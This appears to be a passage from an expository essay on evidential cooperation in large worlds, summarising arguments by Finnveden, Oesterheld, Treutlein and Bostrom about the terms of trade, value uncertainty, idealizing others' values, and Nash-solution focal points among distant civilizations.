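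Finnveden also derives a test for whether any mutually beneficial terms exist. In a large world, with side A and side B and at least one side able to adjust how much it gives, they exist when

(r_AB × r_BA) / (r_AA × r_BB) × (b_A / c_B) × (b_B / c_A) > 1

Here r_AB is the correlation members of A believe exists between their choices and B's, and the other r's are defined the same way. As in the cooperation condition, b and c are the gain and loss from an act of help, and the added letter shows which side gains or loses.

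In his example, paperclip makers can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, and staple makers elsewhere can make either for $6. Correlations are 0.1 between the groups and 0.2 within them. The first fraction is therefore 0.01/0.04, or 0.25, and multiplying it by 1 and by 6 gives 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the groups are equally large, the staple makers have to give up between two and three staples for every paperclip the paperclip makers give up. An equal exchange would leave the paperclip makers worse off.

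The sizes of the groups don't appear in the test, because better terms can make up for being outnumbered. This is why the majority and minority in the first section could both gain once the majority gave less. But in the worked case, where b is ten times c, no terms can make cooperation worthwhile for both sides if DiGiovanni's objection holds for both. Suitable terms would still exist if members of one side were 20 times as correlated with one another as with the other side, and members of the other side only 4 times, because 100/80 is greater than 1.

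The test also assumes that everyone agrees on the relevant numbers and knows that the others do. Finnveden points out that agents may take their own existence as evidence that their kind is common. If the paperclip makers and the staple makers each thought their own group was 30% larger than the other, the figure of 1.5 would fall to about 0.89, and no terms would seem worthwhile to both. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive a lot of variation and uncertainty, but he hasn't shown how much.

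### What the other side values

Deliberators who agreed on a formula would still need to know which values to put into it. Oesterheld thinks people can get at least weak evidence about distant agents' values by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape what minds care about. Idealized deliberators could do this much better, but they might still give different probabilities to the same alien goals.

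Uncertainty about what other agents value reduces their influence much as a lower weight would. Suppose a deliberator knows that some distant agents value art, but not which of five equally likely styles they favour. Work in the right style would be worth 10 to them, and work in any other style would be worth nothing. A guess is therefore worth 2 on average, so she would do better to build a library if they are sure to value it at 3. As Oesterheld notes, a value system that nobody understands will have little influence even if its official weight is high. Agents whose values are easy to guess therefore have an advantage. A deliberator who wanted to equalize gains would have to give obscure values more weight to compensate, but one who wanted to treat every value system alike would not.

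She also has to decide whether to promote what distant agents want now or what they would want after reflection. Suppose they build temples to a god, and would stop if they knew that the god didn't exist. Oesterheld proposes deferring to the agents' own preferences about how to idealize their values. She should promote what they would want with better information if they would want their mistakes corrected, but help with the temples if they would rather keep their faith whatever the evidence.

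Deliberators who favour different reflection procedures can all follow this rule, since none has to impose her own procedure on anyone else. But they need to know what distant agents think about reflection as well as what those agents want, and the agents may be as torn about reflection as people are here. Where the agents' wishes leave several procedures open, the helper has to choose one.

Oesterheld warns against choosing a self-serving way to idealize other agents' values. A hedonist might persuade herself that lovers of wisdom would all want bliss if they thought about it properly. She could then fill her region with bliss, as she always wanted to, and believe she was cooperating. But if she reasons this way, she should expect distant lovers of wisdom to decide that hedonists really want wisdom. If both sides do this, they behave exactly as they would have without ECL and miss the gains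 from trade.

The warning is hard to apply because the hedonist might be right. Some people who value wisdom may come to prefer bliss after reflecting in the way they favour. The hedonist can test her view by asking whether she would accept an equally speculative account of her own values from someone who stood to benefit from it. If all deliberators applied this check, they would probably make fewer errors in their own favour, but they could still disagree about what particular agents would want.

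### Focal points and cosmic norms

People who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point or Schelling point. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could serve as one across the multiverse. It is simple, and it follows from a few plausible conditions: nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, the outcome doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility function or the numbering of the players, and removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change it. A model in which impatient bargainers take turns making offers also leads to the Nash solution.

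Treutlein considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution less suitable, partly because its conditions look more contrived when there are many players. He also objects that if two of three players share the same goal, it gives that goal half of a surplus, while the Nash solution gives it two-thirds. Google Scholar searches turned up more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, but Treutlein admits that this may be because it came first and has a famous name. Distant civilizations have their own histories of economics, so the number of papers on Earth is weak evidence about what they find natural, and the simplicity of the formula is better evidence.

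Even if every civilization discovered Nash's formula, they would still have to supply the disagreement point, the weights for each type and the values themselves. No option for these inputs stands out as clearly as the formula does. Focal points may work better for rougher policies. Oesterheld suggests rules of thumb such as helping other values when it requires only a small sacrifice, and not using resources on a dispute when equally many cooperators are on each side. Finnveden similarly thinks it is fairly clear what it would mean for someone in a very different position to become more inclined to help other value systems. Deliberators who followed such rules would miss some gains from trade, but they could cooperate without solving the bargaining problem.

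Strangers might also coordinate on norms that already exist. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that there may be a normative structure based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host". He argues that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligent AI that conforms to such norms and contributes to the wider cosmic community, and that insisting that our own norms prevail at all costs could be arrogant and unwise. If such norms exist and deliberators can work out what they require, newcomers could adopt them instead of inventing their own terms of cooperation.

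*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the idea of a cosmic host relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether their thinking would converge. This objection is especially serious for the question of whether idealized deliberators would settle on the same terms. Civilizations that never interact can share norms only if each works them out independently, so we can't cite those shared norms as evidence that independent reasoners would agree. A deliberator could resolve to be a good cosmic citizen before knowing what that involved, and others might well do the same, but each would still have to decide how large a share to ask for.
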